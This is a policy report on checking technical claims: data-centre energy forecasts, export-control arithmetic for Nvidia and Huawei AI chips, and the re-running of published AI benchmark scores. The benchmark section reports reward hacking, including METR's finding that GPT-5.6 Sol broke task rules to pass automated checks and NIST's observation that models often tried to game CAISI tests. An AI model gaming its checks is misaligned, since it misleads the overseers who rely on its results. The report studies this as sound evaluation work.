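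The United States has no comparable national data yet. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). In a letter, its administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

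The agency proposed that national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover about 1,400 respondents with sites of at least 1 MW, starting in 2027. Each respondent would need about nine hours to complete it, at a combined cost of $1.2 million a year. The notice does not specify whether responding would be mandatory. Senator Warren's office published a letter arguing that a 1974 law already lets the EIA require energy data from major consumers. The gaps in the Dutch data suggest that the agency should use that power and check that nobody leaves the energy questions blank.

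### Bounding a forecast with meters

A grid planner does not have to wait for these surveys, because the local utility already meters each data centre to bill it. The utility also knows how much power each site may draw under its connection agreement.

Suppose a region's data centres have agreements for 1,000 MW and their combined draw peaked at 550 MW last year, or 55% of that amount. Developers have signed agreements for another 800 MW by 2030 and applied for 3,000 MW more.

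| Forecast | Assumption | Peak in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | existing sites stay at 550 MW; half of the signed capacity opens and draws 55% | 770 MW |
| Middle | existing sites stay at 550 MW; all signed capacity opens and draws 55% | 990 MW |
| High | all existing and signed capacity draws its full entitlement | 1,800 MW |

The forecast leaves out the unsigned applications because developers often apply in several places for the same project. Counting every plan gives much larger numbers. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) estimates that planned data centres in Europe could increase electricity use tenfold, which is best read as an upper limit.

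None of the three forecasts uses a company's efficiency figure. When chips become more efficient, an operator with a 100 MW connection can install more of them and sell more answers, and may still draw 100 MW. The planner can narrow the range each year by checking how quickly new sites approach the maximum power they are entitled to draw.

Metered totals can also expose a bad forecasting method. Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, reports that the EIA expects total US electricity use to grow by 2% this year and next. If a region's use grew at that rate last year from 50 terawatt-hours, it rose by 1 terawatt-hour. A model built from chip sales and efficiency claims might estimate that data centres added 3 terawatt-hours. For that to be true, homes, factories and other users must together have cut their use by 2 terawatt-hours. If their meters show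 no such cut, the model's estimate for last year is wrong, and its forecast for 2030 is unlikely to be right.

Utility meters don't record electricity that a data centre generates on site, for example with gas turbines. The EIA asks about on-site generation in its pilot surveys, and planners should too, because a site whose turbines fail may suddenly need its full supply from the grid.

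## Checking the chip figures behind an export decision

In December 2025 the US government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China, partly because officials had concluded that China's Huawei already offered systems as fast as Nvidia's best. They were roughly right about speed, but the decision should have rested on how much computing power the sales would add to what China could make for itself, which depended on how many chips Huawei could produce. The lowest estimate for 2025 was 200,000 chips, while the officials reportedly expected "a few million" in 2026.

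### The legal measure of a chip's speed

US rules limit chip exports mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit width of the numbers it multiplies. A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition. Data sheets count it as two operations, so 2 × M is the TFLOPS figure they list. That figure has to be the one for dense calculations, and if a chip works at several bit widths, the highest TPP counts.

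| Nvidia chip | Peak performance | Bits | TPP | Lead of the B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 TFLOPS | 16 | 2,368 | 23.6-fold |
| H200 | 989.5 TFLOPS | 16 | 15,832 | 3.54-fold |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 14,000 TFLOPS | 4 | 56,000 | – |

Del Sozzo and colleagues use the two ratios in the last column to describe the H200 decision. Before the decision, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one China could buy. Afterwards it had 3.54 times. Per dollar, the ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.6. The ratios depend on the bit width. At 16 bits, the B300's TPP is 40,000, which is 2.5 times the H200's.

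The law takes a chip's speed from its manufacturer. Under a note to the October 2023 definition of TPP in the Federal Register, the speed is assumed to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". This is evidently a misprint for "a manual or brochure", the wording of an older rule on computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reprinted the definition with the misprint, and its 2026 rule on the H200 refers to the same note. The note also requires the maximum speed "theoretically possible", so a company probably could not escape the limit by printing a low number in its brochure.

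The bureau itself does not fully trust such figures. It warned in 2025 that a chip designer may misstate a chip's performance to the foundry that makes it, and that a contract can forbid the foundry from studying the design file. It preferred to use the process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can check. Multiplying the transistor density of the process by the area of the die gives an upper limit on the number of transistors. The bureau had reason to worry, since TSMC had made nearly three million dies for a company that turned out to be a front for Huawei.

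The laboratory that tests H200s before export must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale beyond its fee, and it chooses its own sample of the chips. But TPP is a theoretical peak, and the rule does not explain how to test one. If a chip multiplies numbers faster than its stated peak allows, the data sheet understates the peak. If it reaches 75% of the stated peak, the test shows only that the true peak is at least 75% of the stated one. To confirm the figure, the laboratory would have to establish how many arithmetic units are active and how fast the clock can run.

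### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The export rules define a dangerous chip by a few numbers, so Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the limits. The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a link speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

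Nvidia derived the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The H800 kept the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic, so its TPP was more than three times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore find the same 3.54-fold gap under the 2022 rule as after the H200 decision. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly needed only a few thousand H800s to train its models, and adapted its software to compensate for the slower links.

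In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it had

- a TPP of 4,800 or more,
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 (2,368 / 814) is below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 has the same 814 mm² die as the H100, but many of its arithmetic units are switched off. The rule divides TPP by the area of the whole die, including the switched-off units. A 600 mm² chip with the same TPP would have had a density of 3.9 and needed a licence.

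Nvidia did not have to slow the H20's memory, because the export rule did not limit memory bandwidth. The memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's, which makes the chip well suited to answering users' questions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), the government privately told chip companies in April 2025 that it would also control chips with a memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes per second. Eight months later the published regulations still did not mention this limit, so anyone who used them to check whether a chip was controlled would have got the wrong answer.

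The government fitted the 2026 rule's limits to chips that already existed. The limits are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that fall below them. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 20,800 for the MI325X, 1% below the limit.

The rule also makes it hard to design another chip for China alone. For each product, the TPP a company exports to China may not exceed half the TPP it has shipped to American customers, so a chip with no American customers cannot be exported to China.

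### The reasons for selling the H200

President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, with the US government to receive a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. According to a person familiar with the deliberations, cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials had considered options ranging from selling no AI chips to China to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. The president chose the H200, the person said, after concluding that the risk was lower because Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance.

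The officials looked mainly at CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. They found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 rack of Blackwell chips. They also relied on estimates that Huawei would make a few million 910Cs in 2026.

If those findings were right, there was a reasonable case for selling. Refusing to sell a chip does little good if the buyer can get an equivalent at home, and it gives the home supplier a protected market. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (August 2025) had made this argument, warning that a shortage of American chips would push China to develop its own. Huawei had done something similar in phones. According to another Brookings article, after the United States cut Huawei off from American technology, the company released the Mate 60 Pro in 2023 with a 7nm processor made in China.

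Economic history also gives some support. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain tried to keep its textile machinery from other countries during the industrial revolution and failed completely. The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a statement in which Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, stressed that the sales would take place under controlled conditions.

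### Was CloudMatrix as fast as the NVL72?

Four days after the announcement, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the commerce secretary to dispute the comparison. He conceded that CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 on a test of single systems, but said it needs more than five times as many chips to do so.

The published specifications support both points. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the 910C at 80% of the H200's TPP, or about 790 TFLOPS at 16 bits. CloudMatrix's 384 chips therefore have a combined peak of about 304,000 TFLOPS. The NVL72 has 72 chips of 2,500 TFLOPS each, or 180,000 in total, so on paper CloudMatrix is 1.7 times as fast.

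DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The article also calls the H100 "60 percent better", but the first figure would make it about 67% better. The H100 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H200, so the 910C delivers only about three quarters of the performance its specifications suggest. DeepSeek is a more reliable source than Huawei because it uses chips and does not sell them, but the article does not say which program DeepSeek ran.

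Three quarters of CloudMatrix's 304,000 TFLOPS peak is 228,000, which is more than the NVL72's 180,000 if Blackwell chips come as close to their peak as the H100 does. Linking so many chips also reduces speed. Nvidia lost between 12% and 33% in MLPerf when it joined four of its racks, and similar losses would leave CloudMatrix with 153,000 to 201,000. The officials' finding of rough equality is therefore plausible for 16-bit work. At 4 bits, a format the 910C lacks, the NVL72 reaches 720,000 TFLOPS, more than twice CloudMatrix's 16-bit peak.

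The Huawei system almost certainly delivers less peak speed per watt than Nvidia's NVL72. It has 5.3 times as many chips but only 1.7 times the peak speed, so it could match the NVL72's efficiency only if it used less than a third as much power per chip, including the rest of the equipment. But a country with plenty of electricity and few chips can still use inefficient ones, and Moolenaar's letter quotes SemiAnalysis as writing that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints".

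Huawei's own statements are of little help, because the company wants customers to think highly of its chips but also has a reason to look harmless to Washington. Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine rival to Nvidia's chips, but his footnote cites a Reuters report from June 2025 with nearly the opposite headline. Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements.

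### How many chips could Huawei make?

The officials' other figure, a few million 910Cs in 2026, was far harder to defend. The Commerce Department, which wrote the H200 rule, had estimated in June that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations collected the other estimates for that year:

| Source | Huawei's output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department (all of China) | 200,000 chips |
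| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 chips, from up to 1.5 million dies |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 chips |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high scenario | 800,000 chips |

If "a few million" means three million, output would have had to grow four- to fifteenfold in a year. Each 910C contains two dies, so Huawei would have needed six million dies, twice as many as TSMC had made for it in 2023 and 2024 together. The Council's high scenario for 2026, meant to be generous to Huawei, had only two million chips, half of them the weaker Ascend 950. Someone may have counted dies as chips, but the public reports do not settle this.

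The estimate became even more doubtful in October 2025, when TechInsights took apart some 910C chips and found that key parts came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Some of Huawei's 2025 output therefore depended on a stock of foreign parts that it couldn't replenish because of export controls. Moolenaar concluded that China might not be able to make the chip in large numbers, or at all. That goes further than the evidence, because taking apart some chips shows where their parts came from, not what Chinese factories could make. But an official who used the 2025 output to project later production would have been counting on supplies that were running out.

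Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. The rule that allowed the sales took effect on the same day.

### What 2026 showed

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei made what *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes as "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" with demand. The admission is more believable than most company statements because it makes Huawei look less able to deliver.

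Two weeks later, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claimed that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) adds that Huawei based this on its own data and acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's market share are hard to get. The claim may well be true and still reveal little about Huawei's output, because US rules and Chinese reluctance to buy Nvidia's chips both held down Nvidia's sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said in January that China was rejecting Nvidia's H200, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

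Revenue gives a rough idea of the quantity. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, after $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sold 400,000 chips in 2025, its revenue was about $19,000 per chip, and $12 billion at that price would be 640,000 chips. To sell three million for $12 billion, it would have to charge $4,000 each. Dossier is a commentary site, and the revenue figure is a company forecast and may include whole systems. The estimate of 640,000 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it would have to be too low by nearly a factor of five for the officials to have been right.

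The Council on Foreign Relations used Huawei's 2025 roadmap to argue that the company would have no chip more powerful than the H200 until the Ascend 960 launched in the last quarter of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the first version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of that year. A roadmap is a company's own estimate for a product that does not exist yet, so forecasts based on it can be wrong in either direction. An earlier launch also doesn't show how many chips Huawei will be able to make.

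### The measurement that the decision needed

Moolenaar and the Council on Foreign Relations both argued that officials should have compared total computing power, meaning each chip's speed multiplied by the number produced. The Council estimated that Huawei produced at most 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and would produce at most 4% as much in 2026. The 2025 estimate is easy to check. In the high scenario, Huawei made 800,000 chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,700 each, for a total of about 10 billion. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips. A fifth were of the H200's generation and the rest were Blackwells with a TPP of 40,000 to 60,000, which gives Nvidia a total of 158 to 230 billion. Huawei's total is therefore 4.4 to 6.4% of Nvidia's.

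That total is good evidence against the claim that Huawei was catching up with Nvidia. It is less useful for deciding whether to allow H200 exports, because even if the officials had been right, Huawei's three million chips in 2026 would have been only about 6% of Nvidia's output. That decision required comparing the proposed exports with China's own production.

The Council on Foreign Relations came closer to this when it calculated the effect of exporting three million H200s in 2026. But it published its analysis a month before the rule, which limits exports to half of American sales and so makes that number unrealistic. Nvidia made about 900,000 chips of the H200's generation in 2025 and, according to its chief executive, about 2.25 million AI chips of all kinds in 2024. Even if all of them had been H200s for American customers, the quota in January 2026 would have been about 1.6 million,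 so the real quota must have been well below that.

The next table divides the computing power of the exports by that of Huawei's output, counting each Ascend chip as 80% of an H200.

| Huawei's output in 2026 | 3 million H200s exported | 1.6 million H200s exported |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Commerce Department's figure for 2025) | 19 times Huawei's output | 10 times |
| 1 million (Council's middle scenario) | 3.8 times | 2 times |
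| 2 million (Council's high scenario) | 1.9 times | equal |
| 3 million ("a few million") | 1.3 times | 0.7 times |

The answer depends far more on the number of chips than on their speed. Counting each Ascend as 60% of an H200, as DeepSeek's result suggests, would raise every entry by a third. The effect of the same exports differs fifteenfold between the Commerce Department's figure and the officials' forecast. The sales look like a modest addition to a strong domestic supply under the high forecast, but they would make up most of the AI computing power China could obtain that year under the low one.

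Huawei sold all the Ascend chips it could make, so H200s would mostly have added to China's total. If Huawei could have made more chips than it could sell, each H200 might have replaced an Ascend and taken revenue from Huawei, as supporters of the sales hoped.

The other measurements suit other decisions. An exporter needs TPP per chip, because a licensing officer has to classify one product at a time and cannot wait for a survey of Chinese factories. Comparing whole systems shows whether a Chinese laboratory can train a large model on domestic equipment, and CloudMatrix is good evidence that it can. Energy per calculation would matter more in a country short of electricity.

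Counting another country's AI chips is difficult, but officials can estimate production from the supply of components instead of relying on rumours. Each chip needs both processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so whichever is scarcer limits output. SemiAnalysis estimated both for 2025 and concluded that memory limited Huawei's production. An intelligence agency with access to customs records and suppliers' order books could make the same calculation with better data.

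## Re-running a published AI benchmark score

Anyone who can use an AI model can check its published benchmark scores by giving it the same questions and marking the answers. Epoch AI did this on a science test for models from eight developers, and its results matched all eight published scores within the margin of error. In two well-known cases, a published score was misleading because the developer had tested a different version of the model from the one it released. Officials should therefore first ask which version the developer tested.

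### How to re-run a score

The tester first needs access to the same version of the model. This has become harder because some developers now put filters in front of their models. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 flagged questions on subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Depending on the tester's settings, the system then refused to answer or passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

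*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports how much this affected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The testing firm Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a wrong answer. The first score ranked second among the models tested, and the other ranked 94th. Opus evidently supplied about two fifths of the correct answers behind the higher score. Customers might experience either result, but neither score measures what Fable 5 could do without the filters, which is what an official worried about dangerous abilities needs to know.

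Next, the tester matches the harness, including the wording of the prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Epoch AI found four different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1 in four public programs that run GPQA Diamond. The tester copies the developer's own settings if the developer has published them.

The tester then runs the benchmark several times, because a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two rival models. Epoch AI says testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results.

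The standard error shows how far chance could have moved the score. For a single run it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. On MMLU, which has about 80 times as many questions, it would be 0.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also warns that the formula gives too small an error when questions come in groups. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct error was three times the simple one.

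Finally, the tester divides the gap between the two scores by its standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the institute's guidance on test statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Someone who wants to know how well a model does science cares about the second, and has to allow for the luck of which questions the benchmark's makers picked. The usual error bars include that luck, so they are too wide for checking a company's score on the same questions.

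Suppose a test has 198 questions, ranging evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. By Miller's formulas, the choice of questions contributes an error of 2.1 points. Random variation in the model's answers contributes 2.9 points for a single run, but only 0.7 points for an average of 16 runs. If the developer and the tester both average 16 runs, a gap of 2 points between their scores is large enough to distinguish from chance. If the developer ran the test only once, the gap has to be about 6 points, however often the tester repeats it. Officials should therefore ask how many runs a published score is based on.

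Published error bars can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. By that estimate, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

### Eight published scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published ones for one model from each of eight developers. It chose the best model it had already tested from each developer.

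| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

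No gap was larger than its standard error, so none was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing unit within NIST, has also reproduced a GPQA score that DeepSeek published.

One such test would usually miss a small exaggeration, though. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to be statistically significant. If a developer had added 2 points to its true score, the test would detect it only about one time in nine.

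Averaging the eight gaps gives a more sensitive test. The mean gap is +0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.96 (the square root of the sum of the eight squared errors, divided by eight). The 95% confidence interval for the average exaggeration is therefore −1.2 to +2.5 points, and zero is well within it. If all eight developers had added 2 points to their scores, this test would have detected it about half the time.

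Mistral doesn't really belong in the average, because it had not published a GPQA score for this model. Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's result that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, the mean gap is 1.1 points, with an error of 1.0, and six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this result only hints at slight exaggeration.

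These error estimates are rough in any case. They stay at 2 to 3 points despite Epoch AI's many runs, so they must include chance variation in which questions are on the test, which cancels out when two scores on the same test are compared. They also omit the chance variation in the developers' own runs, which does affect the comparison. Still, the comparison is good evidence that none of the eight scores was inflated by 10 points. An exaggeration of one or two points can decide who leads a ranking, but it should seldom change a government's decision.

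### How much the harness can change a score

GPQA Diamond is among the easiest benchmarks to repeat because it is a multiple-choice test. When Epoch AI ran it on OpenAI's gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agent benchmarks depend far more on the harness. In SWE-bench Verified, the model repairs bugs in real software with tools the harness provides. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. The interface used to connect to the model also matters. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a common standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

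The rule for which answer formats count can also change a score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A", its index score for Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of Meta's two new models, rose from 36 to 43. The larger model, Maverick, gained only one point, so the old rule had also distorted the comparison between them.

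Most of these problems make a model look worse than it is. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts returned errors, cut answers short or set lower length limits than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason. The hosts also served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, which matters because officials most want an independent score when a model is new. An outside score below the developer's is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration until the tester has tried the developer's own service and checked for failed or truncated answers. Such faults may even explain why developers' scores were slightly higher on average in the GPQA comparison.

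Developers also have technical trouble. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) noted. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own result on the 18th of that month, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In Epoch AI's test, the released model solved about 10% of the problems.

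This 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the standard errors of their scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively. The gap is about four times its standard error of 3.7 points.

According to the news site BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing time per question or a different subset of problems. The different subset probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. If the 290 problems include the original 180, a model that solved 45 of those would score 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed every new problem.

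OpenAI had disclosed one reason in December, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". In April, Wenda Zhou, also of OpenAI, added that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, confirmed that the public version was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

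The problem with OpenAI's figure was therefore that it was measured under favourable conditions. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the company led with the higher one, 25%. The difference soon hardly mattered to customers, because OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did better than o3 on the same test. The 25% was misleading only to people who took it as a description of the product. For a government trying to judge how far the technology had come, it was arguably the more useful number, because it showed what OpenAI could do when it spent more on computing.

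Epoch AI published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, even though OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark. But Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors to the benchmark had not known about the funding.

### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place. That score was for "an experimental chat version", according to the announcement, which Willison quotes. LMArena then tested the version that people could download, and The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd.

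Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions and had optimised this one for conversation, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena replied that Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions. He said some users were getting poor results because services had not yet set up the model properly.

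Al-Dahle's explanation is plausible for ordinary benchmarks, because hosting companies often make such mistakes, and Epoch AI later came within 2.8 points of Meta's GPQA score for Maverick. But it does not explain the LMArena ranking, which was another result obtained under favourable conditions, since Meta advertised the score of a model that nobody could download.

Selective publication probably contributed too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena in the month before the launch. LMArena let a few large developers do this and publish only the score they preferred. To see how much luck alone could add, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If Meta's 27 versions had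 all been equally good and had the same margin, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, and they could not see how Meta's private versions scored, but neither point affects the statistical argument.

An LMArena score may also measure the wrong thing. It reflects which answers visitors to a website liked, which tells a ministry little about whether a model can analyse a contract. When LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, even the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The Decoder noted that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

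### Models that satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task

Most benchmarks use a program to mark the answers. A capable model sometimes finds a way to pass the program's check without doing the task. Testers who notice this have to decide how to count those runs, and their decision can affect the score more than the model's ability does.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 properly, passes 20 by gaming the check and fails the other 40. It scores 40% if the tester counts the gamed tasks as failures, 60% if they count as successes and 50% if the tester discards them.

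The effect was far larger when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more rule-breaking by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness.

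| How METR counted the rule-breaking runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because few of the tasks are long. If a model appears to succeed on most of them, METR has to extrapolate to tasks longer than any in the test. The middle estimate has such a wide interval because leaving out the rule-breaking runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

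METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual method best suits an official who wants to know what work the model does reliably, since a customer gains nothing from a task that only looks finished. But counting rule-breaking as failure could understate the model's ability, because a model that broke the rules might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models break the rules, so another tester might get a different estimate with the same tasks.

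METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the independent test relied in part on the company's own figures. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval for the text. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

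In late 2025, NIST reported that models often tried to game CAISI's benchmarks but seldom succeeded on most of them. A developer that counts successful cheating in its score is publishing a figure that partly measures cheating instead of ability, perhaps without knowing it. An official who receives an agent score should ask whether anyone read the logs and how they counted any cheating they found.

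### How rarely anyone re-runs a score

Of the model-benchmark pairings that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Most of the scores would also be hard to repeat, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a re-run. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, where the harness matters most, none of the results included the agent's plan or the limits on its time and budget.

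Türkoğlu found third-party evaluations in only 8 of 40 reports on open-weight models. The count could be off by a few, because language models read and classified the reports and no person has checked the results. The sample also left out 80 models whose documentation linked to no paper, and outside evaluations are probably even rarer among those. Outsiders can download open-weight models, so lack of access cannot explain the low number.

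## Testing AI models on tasks the developer did not choose

Re-running a developer's published tests checks only the results that the developer chose to report. In spring 2026 CAISI reproduced a science score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported for its V4 Pro model, and then gave the model a wider set of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's implied about eight. Most of the difference came from three tests that were not in DeepSeek's report. But CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and several other analysts have measured a smaller gap.

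### Which benchmarks developers report

Developers have hundreds of benchmarks to choose from and seldom choose the same ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (39%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. Two announcements may therefore have few benchmarks in common.

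Developers also change what they say a test measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 54% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An official who follows a company's "reasoning" results from one model to the next could be comparing different tests without noticing.

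Some developers also create the benchmarks they use to test their models. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and used on its own models, more than half of them from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

Many of these changes have innocent explanations. Old tests become too easy as models improve, and a company that has taught its model to use a browser needs to test that skill. During 2025, announcements featured fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge and more tests of agents. But a developer that chooses which results to publish can also drop a test because the result was poor. The study cannot separate the two motives, since nobody outside the companies knows which scores they left out. It also covers only one year.

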